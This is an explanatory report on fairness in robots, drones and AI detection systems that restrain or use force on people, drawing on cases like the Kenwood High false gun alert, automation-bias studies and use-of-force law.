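# Fairness when robots decide whom to use force on or restrain

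## How a robot comes to act on one person

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a robot, drone or gun turret. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) mentions machines that already patrol public spaces as guards and others that look after people in elder-care homes. Some embodied AI can spray, strike, block or hold a person, and software increasingly helps pick out which person. Fairness here concerns whom the machines stop, hurt or hold, whom they protect, and whether there are good reasons for the difference. Such machines are still few. The newsroom Proof News counted at least 21 security-robot systems in the United States over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

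In a hypothetical case, a wheeled patrol robot is crossing a shopping-centre car park at eleven at night. A sixteen-year-old boy in a hooded top stands between two parked cars, waiting for a lift and holding a phone at hip height. The robot could roll past him, order him to leave, block his way, or trigger a call that brings armed police.

*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses a common definition of a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and then acts. A robot's decision whether to act on a particular person is easier to examine in five steps: detecting a person, classifying what the person is doing, estimating the risk, choosing an action, and obtaining human approval or proceeding without it.

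### From the camera to the action

Detection software marks out regions of an image that look like a person, a gun or a knife, and gives each region a confidence score. If the score falls below a set threshold, the system carries on as though nothing were there. Darkness and parked cars make the boy hard to detect, and if the robot fails to register him at all, it may drive into him. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), an account of a humanoid safety robot for industrial sites, attributes its failed trials mainly to missed detections in extreme lighting or behind obstacles. Detection can also depend on a person's appearance. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races.

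Once the software has found the boy, it has to classify what he is doing. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 kinds of event that a patrol robot's video might show, from arson and shooting down to loitering, crowd gathering and wearing a face mask. The researchers developed the list with American police officers. The software could label the boy's behavior "loitering" or, because of the phone, "carrying suspicious object". One officer told the researchers that a gathering that is acceptable in public may count as suspicious loitering on private property. The right label therefore depends on who owns the land and why the boy is there, which a camera doesn't record. Systems already in use have equally loose categories. ASIS International describes a robot dog on a bank's campus that looks for people who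 appear to be loitering or hiding.

Estimating risk means turning that label into a degree of danger. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026), a student project in India, describes one way to do this. A detector looks for guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods. When a detection clears the threshold, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) examines a few seconds of footage around that moment. It screens out innocent behaviour and writes a report on the rest. A final stage sorts the case into one of four levels, from low to critical, and sends an alert automatically. The students measured only the detector. On 1,588 test images it found about 76% of the weapons, and about one in seven of its detections was wrong. They published no figures on how often the later stages judge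 behaviour correctly, although those stages would have to tell the boy from a thief.

Risk estimates are most open to prejudice when there is little other evidence. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) ran a matched-pair test in which eleven language models classified the same emergency call transcripts with and without one demographic detail about the suspect. The detail changed the classification most when the call contained no sign of a threat. A robot using cameras may behave differently from a model reading text, but the boy in the car park is a case of this kind. He has done nothing, so the robot has little to score except his hood, skin and age.

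A robot can choose the wrong action even when every earlier step went right. Older alarm systems pair each trigger with a fixed reaction. The robot in *SafeGuard ASF* instead selects a response in a reasoning stage that takes 0.72 to 1.23 seconds, which allows a better fit but also leaves more room for a bad choice. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that a patrol robot took 2.5 to 25.2 seconds to turn an image into an explanation or alert, after which it could set off sirens and simulated phone calls. Such a delay is a separate hazard, because within 25 seconds the boy may have been picked up and somebody else may be standing between the cars.

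In some systems, the last step is human approval. In a design from Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, the system flags "a lying, loitering or trespassing person", the robot drives to the spot, and an officer watching the live picture confirms the emergency or dismisses it as a false alarm, such as people playing frisbee. Other systems act without an officer's approval. Knightscope, which makes the K5 patrol robot, wrote in *How Security Robots & AI Are Deterring Extended Loitering and Criminal Vagrancy* (2019) that its machines can automatically broadcast warnings when they detect a person, depending on the place or time of day. In SDM's *County Pilot Validates RAD's AI Technology in Real-World Crime Prevention & Response* (2025), the vendor RAD claims that its AI agent called out police five times by itself within two weeks, and that all five were successes.

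Human approval can also fail as a safeguard when a person correctly says no but force follows anyway. This happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in a case involving fixed cameras rather than a robot. Gun-detection software from Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a sixteen-year-old sitting outside after football practice. The Banner reported that Omnilert's reviewers thought the image looked like a gun and passed it on. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and its cancellation by safety staff at 7:05 to 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Allen said police pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only a crisp packet.

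Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, and that zooming in could make a user miss the cancellation message. Another school district, Charles County, sends the same vendor's alerts only to its security team, and its safety director told The Banner that it had had no false positives. One district's record is limited evidence, but sending alerts only to the security team removes the route by which a cancelled alert reached the police at Kenwood.

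### Telling people apart, and treating them worse

Discrimination can be wrongful, but in its neutral sense it means telling things apart. A robot near people needs to be good at this, because it has to tell a child from a bollard and a phone from a pistol. Doing it more accurately protects people. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call in Chula Vista, California, about a man waving a gun. The operator of a police drone saw that the object was a cigarette lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed.

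Wrongful discrimination means disadvantaging people without good reason along lines such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. Lawyers and philosophers divide it into two kinds. The first, direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. If the robot blocks the boy's way because he is Black, and would have rolled past a white boy standing in the same place with the same phone, that is direct discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it.

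Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others. For example, Knightscope's automatic broadcasts tell everyone found on the premises after closing time to leave. This rule mentions no group, but in practice it falls mostly on people with nowhere else to sleep, and Knightscope's own article links vagrancy to mental illness and income inequality. Such a burden is not wrong in itself, since the owner may have a sound reason for clearing the site. Whether the rule is fair then depends on how strong that reason is and whether a gentler rule would work as well.

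The choice of where robots patrol can produce the same effect before any camera switches on. Isaacs and colleagues note that police technologies go disproportionately to poorer neighbourhoods and communities of colour. They imagine a robot that enforces traffic law wherever past records predict violations. Those records partly reflect where officers chose to look, so the robot would return to the same streets and add to the record there. They also see a real possibility of improvement, because a machine without an officer's implicit bias could stop every driver who breaks a rule, or none of them.

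The Kenwood dispute shows why the two kinds need separate answers. The Banner reported that the inspector general concluded Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software does not use race or gender. By this account, the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert. This answers the charge that the software discriminates directly, but not whether a detector that responds to hands and objects raises more false alarms for some students than for others. That was one of the complaints behind the investigation, and only a count by group could settle it. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. No property of the software can answer that question, because it concerns the human step.

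### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the system treats a harmless person as a threat or as someone who needs restraint. Restraint means limiting someone's movement by holding, blocking, strapping or locking. A miss occurs when the system fails to detect a person or a real threat. Both errors injure people, although people tend to think of the false alarm as an injustice and the miss as a technical shortfall.

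A robot that fails to detect someone can hit them. At a martial-arts show in the Chinese city of Urumqi, a humanoid robot performing a roundhouse kick accidentally struck a child in the stomach, according to Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), a Slovenian report. Other collisions may not have been detection failures. Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, reported that a K5 had knocked down and run over a 16-month-old child. Knightscope said in a statement published by The Robot Report (2016) that the robot veered left to avoid the child, the child ran backwards into it, and the robot stopped. If the company is right, the K5 did detect the child, and the weakness was in a heavy machine's ability to avoid a toddler who changes direction.

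Other misses leave a victim unprotected. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead in the cafeteria, wounded two more and killed himself. A district spokesman confirmed that the school's Omnilert gun-detection software had not detected the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). The district told WPLN News that the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert said that its software ran on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the one in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. On either account, the students' protection depended on where adults had placed and aimed the equipment, so a group that spends its time outside the covered area would be less protected.

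Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues did so deliberately in a system for reviewing patrol-robot video. In night-time footage with 22 student actors, 56% of the segments that the system flagged showed no event on the list, and it missed about 21% of the segments that did show one. Gemini 2.0, the older Google model on which the system was built, was wrong in 38% of its flags but missed 63% of the events. The researchers preferred the first result because officers would review each flag before anyone acted. The same setting would be hard to defend in a robot that acts on its own flags. One group could also suffer both kinds of error. If a camera renders dark skin poorly, a robot could be more likely both to run into a dark-skinned person and to mistake that person for a gunman.

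### What a body changes

A biased loan or hiring program can do grave damage, but usually through a recorded decision that the applicant can challenge and the bank or employer can at least partly reverse. Physical action leaves much less time for a challenge or reversal. Bias in embodied AI, Perlo and colleagues write, "can have immediate and irreversible physical consequences"; their example is a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures an innocent passer-by. At Kenwood, police arrived nineteen minutes after the alert, which is longer than a robot would usually need to act, but Allen had no chance to contest anything in that time. When the inspector general reported the following month, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where police had apprehended him.

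A robot also changes the scene it is judging, whereas a loan program leaves the application as it was. If the machine in the car park turns towards the boy and sounds a warning, he may well run. Someone running between parked cars at night looks more like a thief than someone standing there, so the robot may make a second mistake because of how the boy reacted to its first.

### From a spoken order to lethal force

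In this report, force means any physical action meant to stop, move, hurt or deter a person. A spoken order falls just short of force. The robot touches nobody, but the listener has to guess what will happen if he stays. Knightscope's robots add a strobe light visible from over 1,000 feet and a looping patrol sound, which the company says make a place unpleasant to linger in. Blocking someone's path is a further step, followed by holding or strapping, which a care robot might do to a patient who could fall.

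The next level up is less-lethal weapons, which makers design to incapacitate or deter people without killing them, though they can kill. Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have used robots carrying pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. The American company Axon announced a drone with a Taser, an electric stun weapon, but later paused the work. Axon also bought a firm whose drones can fire five bursts of sound at 165 decibels, compared with roughly 140 for a handgun shot. Lethal force is the highest level, and police have rarely used robots for it. In 2016, officers in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it. An unarmed patrol robot can also expose someone to these higher levels of force, because its alert may bring officers with guns.

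## Finding out whether the machine or its operator decides

The five steps from detecting a person to approving an action may be split between software and people. A robot may steer itself, find people and even speak to them without help, yet take no physical action until someone presses a button. An assessor has to record whether software, a remote pilot, a guard or a police officer takes each step, because that determines where to look for unfairness. If an officer picks out every target, flaws in the detection software may hardly matter, but the officer's record matters a great deal. If software picks the targets and the officer only agrees, most of the testing has to focus on the software.

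### Patrol robots

Patrol robots are the most autonomous of these machines, though they do the least to people. Proof News has counted at least 21 American deployments since 2015, and *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which it published with 404 Media in 2026, reports that at least 13 of them have ended. The reporters contacted contract holders and searched news coverage, so both figures are minimums. Knightscope held the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

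A hired security robot usually drives its own rounds and records what it passes. The city of Salem, Oregon, put three Daxbot robots in a downtown car park for three months to deter trespassers. The robots recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the parking rules and shared data with police. At a campus in Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot told an onlooker to leave the premises. Adam Pioth, who filmed the scene and visited the robots often, said they later stopped shouting that he was trespassing and only halted, then rolled on slowly. Such an order may come from software or from a guard talking through the loudspeaker, and the person who hears it can't tell which.

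An unarmed patrol robot can get in someone's way, but otherwise it can bring about force only by summoning a person who is able to use it. That person normally decides whether to come and what to do on arrival, even when software summons them, as RAD's agent does. Some of the withdrawn robots seem to have had little effect. Dublin, Ohio, ended its pilot in May 2026 after less than ten months, and a city spokeswoman said the robot had failed to identify any criminal incidents or lead to any tickets or arrests. Without arrests, there is nothing to compare across racial groups, which is one reason patrol robots have produced so little evidence about fairness despite their autonomy. Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards and plans to combine them with its robots, which would give people more of the decisions.

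### Police robots under remote control

Police robots can do more to a person, and officers control them more closely. Kelly (2025) reported in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs) in the United States and Canada use Spot, a 75-pound four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that can climb stairs and open doors. Spot can run some missions by itself, such as looking for gas leaks, but in police work an operator guides it with a tablet while watching live video. Other officers can watch the video on a larger screen.

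In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot to corner him, then used tear gas. Cornering someone counts as force in the sense used here because it blocks his way. But officers had chosen whom to corner before the robot moved, and software had no part in that choice. In St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2022, police used Spot to watch a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, and to check whether the man was armed. The robot gave officers information they could use to make their own decision, and such information can lead them to avoid force as easily as to use it.

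With robots like these, unfairness is more likely to come from the choice of incident than from the camera. When the New York Police Department tried out a robot dog, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected that police were testing it on low-income communities of colour. The department returned the robot in 2021 after a public outcry, but later revived the programme and bought two. Boston Dynamics says it makes police customers set out how they will use Spot before it ships one. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Kelly that the public can't rely on a company's goodwill for this and that legislatures should set the rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, accepts robots in situations that police have specified in writing in advance. Whoever enforces the rules, an assessor can compare actual deployments with a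 written list of permitted situations.

The best-known killing by a police robot followed the same pattern. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, describe the 2016 Dallas standoff with a sniper who had killed five police officers and injured nine other people. After negotiations failed, David Brown, then the city's police chief, approved a plan to send a robot towards the sniper and detonate the explosives it carried. Police identified the man, chose the method and set off the charge. The robot let them attack from a distance, but no software judged whether he was dangerous.

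On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots armed with explosives in extreme situations, where lives were at stake and no alternative was available. Only a small number of high-ranking officers could make that decision. A week later, the supervisors voted unanimously for a temporary ban and sent the matter back to a committee (Crowe, 2022, *Developing policies for cops using robots with lethal force*). The robots could not have chosen whom to kill, although critics called them "killer robots". The supervisors were deciding whether human officers should be able to kill this way.

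### Drones in schools

Remote control doesn't always leave the operator time to think. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine American schools (three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado) were due to have drones that fly at an attacker. Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, makes the drones and calls its service Campus Guardian Angel. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, installed the first system. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported plans for 39 drones in that building.

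A teacher sends an alert by pressing a panic button or using a phone app. Staff in the Austin control room can then activate the drones while they investigate the alert and notify emergency services, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026). A drone may therefore be on its way before anyone has confirmed that there is an attacker. A pilot flies it through the corridors using live video, at up to 50 miles an hour according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026).

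When the drone encounters a gunman, its pilot orders him through a loudspeaker to drop the weapon. The Washington Times (2025) reported that if he refuses, the pilot escalates through sirens, pepper rounds and flash-bang grenades to ramming him with the drone. More recent descriptions, such as *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026), list sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel.

Under the company's rules, only a sworn officer of the school district may authorise force against a shooter, The Washington Times reported. That approval is hard to fit into the company's timetable. Justin Marston, its chief executive, wants the team to respond within 5 seconds, confront the shooter within 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" him within 50. That leaves about 35 seconds between confronting a person and disabling him. In that time the pilot has to judge that this is the attacker, give the order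 and let him obey it, and the officer has to authorise force. The officer could save time by authorising force before the drone has anyone in view, but the officer would then be approving force against "the shooter" in general, and the pilot alone would decide who that is.

Matt Dubnik, a Georgia state legislator who supports the drones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they could protect schools with no police officer on site, and that the state would try them in schools with and without one. In a school without an officer, somebody elsewhere would presumably have to authorise force, probably with no better view than the pilot's.

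Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school security consultancy, worries that a drone might go after a fleeing student, or that a pilot might mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially if a teacher has raised a false alarm. Michael Dorn, another school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate the attacker before he moves. The company says its staff can talk directly to the teachers who raised the alarm. It also argues that its drones are safer than a school police officer with a loaded sidearm. That is a fair point when a student is mistaken for a gunman, since pepper gel is far less likely to kill than a bullet. It is less reassuring if the drones bring force into incidents where no officer would have fired. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could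 intervene if a student pulled a knife.

Nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting. The company's drills and demonstrations nearly always include an attacker to find, so they are weak evidence of how often a pilot would pick the wrong person. Florida intends to review violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer, but none of those measures counts the people a drone confronts by mistake. In 2022, most members of Axon's ethics board resigned over Axon's plan for Taser drones, partly because they feared the drones would stun innocent students.

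| System | Who picks out the person | Who approves force | Time for the decision | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robots | Software or a remote guard | Guards or police who answer the call; often nobody for a spoken warning | Until a guard or officer arrives | Record, warn, summon help |
| Spot | Police | Police at the scene | No fixed limit | Watch, open doors, corner someone |
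| Dallas, 2016 | Police | The police chief | Hours of standoff | Carry explosives |
| San Francisco policy, 2022 | Police | A few senior officers | No fixed limit | Carry explosives (banned a week later) |
| School drones, 2026 | A remote pilot, after a teacher's alert | A sworn school district officer | About 35 seconds, on the company's targets | Siren, strobe, pepper gel, ramming |

### What the missing case means for the evidence

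In every row of the table, a person must act before the software's output can lead to physical force. There is no publicly documented case of a civilian robot choosing by itself to use force on a particular person. Collisions like the one between the K5 and the toddler don't count, because no person or program was directing the robot to stop the child. Even with the turrets that Israel has installed in the West Bank, which use software to track targets, a soldier does the firing. A case could have gone unreported, since operators seldom publish their logs, but if such uses of force were common, some would probably have reached the courts or the press.

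Most of the evidence about fairness comes from testing components separately: a detector run on stored images, a language model given call transcripts, or volunteers at a simulated control desk. Nobody has measured a complete system, from the camera to the use of force, across groups of people, which limits what anyone can know about how fair such systems are. An assessor has to combine the results for each component, and small differences between groups can grow when combined.

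In a simple model where software raises alarms and a person approves or rejects them, the share of harmless people who suffer force is the software's false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves. Suppose the software flags 2% of harmless people in one group and 1% in another, and the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the false alarms about the first group and 5% of those about the second. Force then falls on 0.2% of harmless people in the first group and 0.05% in the second. The software and the reviewer each have twice the error rate for the first group, so its harmless members are four times as likely to suffer force. A reviewer who rejected every false alarm would reduce both figures to zero.

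### Whether people overrule the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement, or a second look, would have served better. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested it in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a quick run of aerial images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people still reversed their answers about two-thirds of the time overall. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about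 half the time.

Those participants did worse with an adviser than they would have without one. Their task was also unusually hard, because they couldn't look at the marked image again and had to weigh a fading memory against the machine's confidently worded advice. A security officer who can replay the video is in a better position, though how much better probably depends on whether the job leaves the officer with the time and inclination to do so.

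Work on less dramatic tasks suggests that the inclination is easily weakened. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling exercise. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged, which made disagreeing more work than agreeing, engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did. Nobody's safety was at stake in the exercise, but control rooms often have the same imbalance of effort. A system favours confirming alerts if dismissing one means filling in a form while confirming it takes one click.

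People don't always defer to machines, though. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore leave operators more trusting than before, which is a reason to measure how they behave after training instead of counting who attended.

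None of these experiments used security staff handling real alerts, and the real figures available suggest the opposite. Baltimore County's schools have had thousands of alerts from Omnilert's gun-detection software since 2023, and The Banner reported that the state inspector general found fewer than 1% of them required a call to police. Reviewers who let so few alerts through are clearly not approving whatever the software sends them. But the figure doesn't prove that they look carefully, because a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right about 99% of the time while missing any real gun.

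### How a correct "no" failed at Kenwood

The district's reviewers correctly identified the October 2025 alert at Kenwood High School as a false alarm within about two minutes, so automation bias among them does not explain what happened. Omnilert stresses that its system is designed to find possible threats and pass them to people for review, according to a CNN report carried by ABC17 News. The review worked by that standard, but police still pointed guns at Taki Allen.

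According to the official account by Baltimore County Public Schools, three people reviewed and cancelled the alert: the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a safe-schools facilitator who belonged to the county police department. So someone in the police department knew the alert was false. Under the district's procedure, only the safety office was supposed to call police, and everyone else received alerts "for awareness purposes". But fifteen people received this one, ten of them from the police department, and nothing in the software stopped a recipient from acting on it. The principal passed it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.

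In effect, one person revived an alert that had taken several people to cancel. If, for example, each of fifteen recipients independently has a 1% chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Sending alerts to more people just to keep them informed raises that chance, however good the official reviewers are.

The message also changed on its way to patrol officers. The first to arrive was answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which left out both the doubt in the original alert and the decision to cancel it. Officers who hear a report like that have little reason to suspect that it came from a software alert, or to ask who has checked it.

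Officers used force on more students than the software had flagged. Allen and three friends are suing, and *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes their complaint. It alleges that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and that officers forced all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. It also quotes an officer telling the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." All four are Black. If the complaint is accurate, an audit that counted alerts would have recorded one false alarm and missed that officers restrained four people because of it.

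The inspector general's inquiry found that staff were poorly prepared. The district said principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance logs, and investigators could not confirm the claim. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app so that they all see the same display, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police that November. Alerting fewer people seems the most useful of these changes, since it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a procedure under stress.

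Accounts still differ on what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general ruled out the packet and blamed the way Allen held his hand, near hip or pocket level. In body-camera footage that WMAR-2 News described, officers showed Allen the picture afterwards, and he disagreed that it looked like a gun. The error may be rare if shiny packaging caused it. But if an object at hip height was enough, the same software might flag the boy in the car park with his phone, and a tester would need to check whether it does so equally often for everyone who stands that way.

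The students filed their suit in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the school system and the county (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). Whatever the court decides about liability, the case may produce records that other assessors have lacked, such as those showing what each recipient saw and when.

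### Questions for the people who run the system

An assessor should start with the operator's screen, checking whether it shows live video or a single frame, and whether the software's label is already on the picture when it appears. The Chula Vista operator who recognised a cigarette lighter had a live view of the man, whereas Kenwood's principal was enlarging an image on a phone. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that operators should record their own judgement before they see the software's. The screen should also make a cancellation impossible to overlook, and the assessor should check whether a cancellation stops everyone else from acting.

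The assessor should take the time allowed for a decision from logs, not from a sales target. For each use of force, the logs should show when the operator first saw the person and when the operator gave approval. Very short gaps between the two, repeated over many cases, suggest that the operator was approving without looking. The assessor should also find out what happens when the time runs out. In a safe design, silence counts as a refusal, and the machine waits or backs off.

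The rate at which operators overrule alerts is easy to misread, as the Baltimore County figure shows. Operators may rarely overrule alerts because the software is excellent or because they have stopped thinking about them. If they overrule alerts often, they may be reviewing carefully, or the software may be so poor that they dismiss its alerts by habit. An assessor can test for this by adding staged cases with known answers, some harmless and some dangerous, to the normal stream. Varying the race, age and sex of the people in these cases lets the assessor check whether operators correct the software's mistakes equally well for everyone. The log should also record how many people each approved alert affected, including bystanders.

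Finally, the assessor should ask what the machine does when it loses contact with its operator. According to FindLaw, the school drones use the school's wifi to reach its surveillance cameras. That wifi could be unreliable in an emergency, when many frightened people are using their phones. A drone that loses its connection might hover, land, return to its box or carry on with its last command. If it carries on, it could ram someone the pilot can no longer see. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a heavy robot that stops in a doorway blocks everyone behind it. The assessor should have the operator cut the connection during a trial, while the machine is moving towards a dummy, and watch what it does.

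## Setting the rule for when force is allowed

An assessor who knows who makes each decision still needs a standard for judging it. If a patrol robot blocks one teenager and rolls past another, the difference is unfair only if the two were alike in the ways that ought to matter. The rule for force defines those ways, so it has to be set before any testing. A rule that allows force against anyone "suspicious" is too vague to break, and no test could show that a robot applies it unequally.

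### Four conditions from the United Nations

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) are the usual starting point. They are not a treaty, but according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding international law. A rule for robots can borrow four conditions from them: necessity, last resort, proportionality and imminence.

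Force is necessary when nothing milder would achieve a legitimate aim, such as stopping an assault. Last resort means that officers try non-violent means first and use force only if those fail or hold no promise of working. With the boy in the car park, the robot could wait, since he will leave when his lift arrives. Proportionality limits force according to the seriousness of the offence and the importance of the aim, so force can be necessary and still be excessive. If knocking the boy down were the only way to stop him from crossing private land, the owner would have to put up with the trespass.

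Imminence means that the harm is about to happen. The Basic Principles apply this condition to firearms. Officers may shoot at someone to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related situations, such as arresting a person who poses that danger and resists. They may kill intentionally only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". A rule for robots could sensibly require imminence for milder force too, because software has the least evidence when it predicts what somebody will do later.

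Before using firearms, officers must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to obey, unless the delay would endanger someone. A robot could easily give this warning unfairly. A deaf person or someone who speaks only Spanish would not understand a recorded warning in English. If the robot treats silence as defiance, it will use force on such people more often, even though its rule mentions no group.

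### Reasonableness in American law

American courts ask the broader question of whether the force was reasonable. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot and killed Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary, even though the officer was reasonably sure he was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force on a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or to others.

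*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the reasonableness test to all force during a stop or arrest. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried into a shop for orange juice, seen the queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Nothing had happened at the shop, but Graham came away with a broken foot. The court told judges to take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and to weigh how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to anyone, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

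Under *Graham*, courts don't consider the officer's motives, which limits the test as a check on fairness. If a robot's operator blocked every Black teenager who gave a borderline reason and let every white teenager with the same reason go, each block might still pass as reasonable, because courts look at one encounter at a time. Other laws prohibit racial discrimination, but an assessor who asks only whether each use of force was reasonable could miss it.

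In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that judges deciding whether a police shooting was reasonable must consider everything relevant that led up to it. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, unable to see inside, shot him dead. The lower courts considered only the two seconds in which Felix was clinging to the moving car, and found that he could reasonably have feared for his life. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent.

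A robot's log therefore has to start well before the robot uses any force. If the boy ran because the robot came at him with a siren, his running is weak evidence that he is a thief. The court did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against the officer. Rule writers can settle this question for robots by refusing to count a person's reaction to the robot as evidence of a threat.

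American law also allows more force than the UN standard does. Officers may use a reasonable amount, not merely the minimum, as a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out.

### What a private guard's robot may do

Most patrol robots are used by shopping centres, landlords and car parks, whose guards generally have no police powers. The Basic Principles cover only officials with those powers, and the constitutional limits in *Graham* generally bind the state, not private companies. But guards are no freer to use force than police officers, because in most places they have roughly the same rights as any member of the public. They may defend themselves or others, ask a trespasser to leave, and make an arrest in limited circumstances. Many American states also let shopkeepers briefly detain a suspected shoplifter. A guard who goes further risks an assault charge or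 a false imprisonment claim, usually without the legal immunity that often protects police.

A police officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime. A private guard normally has no such general power, so a robot working for one doesn't either. Blocking one exit from a car park while another stays open is probably not false imprisonment, but trapping someone in a corner could be.

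Courts dealt with machines that use force for an absent owner long before robots. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The gun badly wounded a man who had come to take old bottles and jars. The owners could not lawfully have shot him in person, and using a device gave them no greater right to do so. A patrol robot can tell people apart better than a rigged shotgun can, but the same limit applies to its owner.

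### Whether a robot can plead self-defence

Officers often justify force by saying they were in danger. An officer who acts through a robot can't use that justification, because the robot has no life to lose. Force that has no other justification is therefore unjustified. If this argument holds, the rule for robots should be much stricter than the rule for people.

Police rely heavily on danger to themselves to justify force. That danger decided *Barnes* in the lower courts, and it also supports lesser powers, such as patting down a suspect's clothes for weapons. Isaacs and colleagues separate legal rules that constrain police from rules that give them extra latitude because the job is dangerous. They argue that the constraints should carry over to robots, since an arbitrary search is no less harmful when a machine carries it out. They think much of the latitude should not carry over, because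 a robot has little reason to pat anyone down and police have little justification for shooting someone who shoots at a robot.

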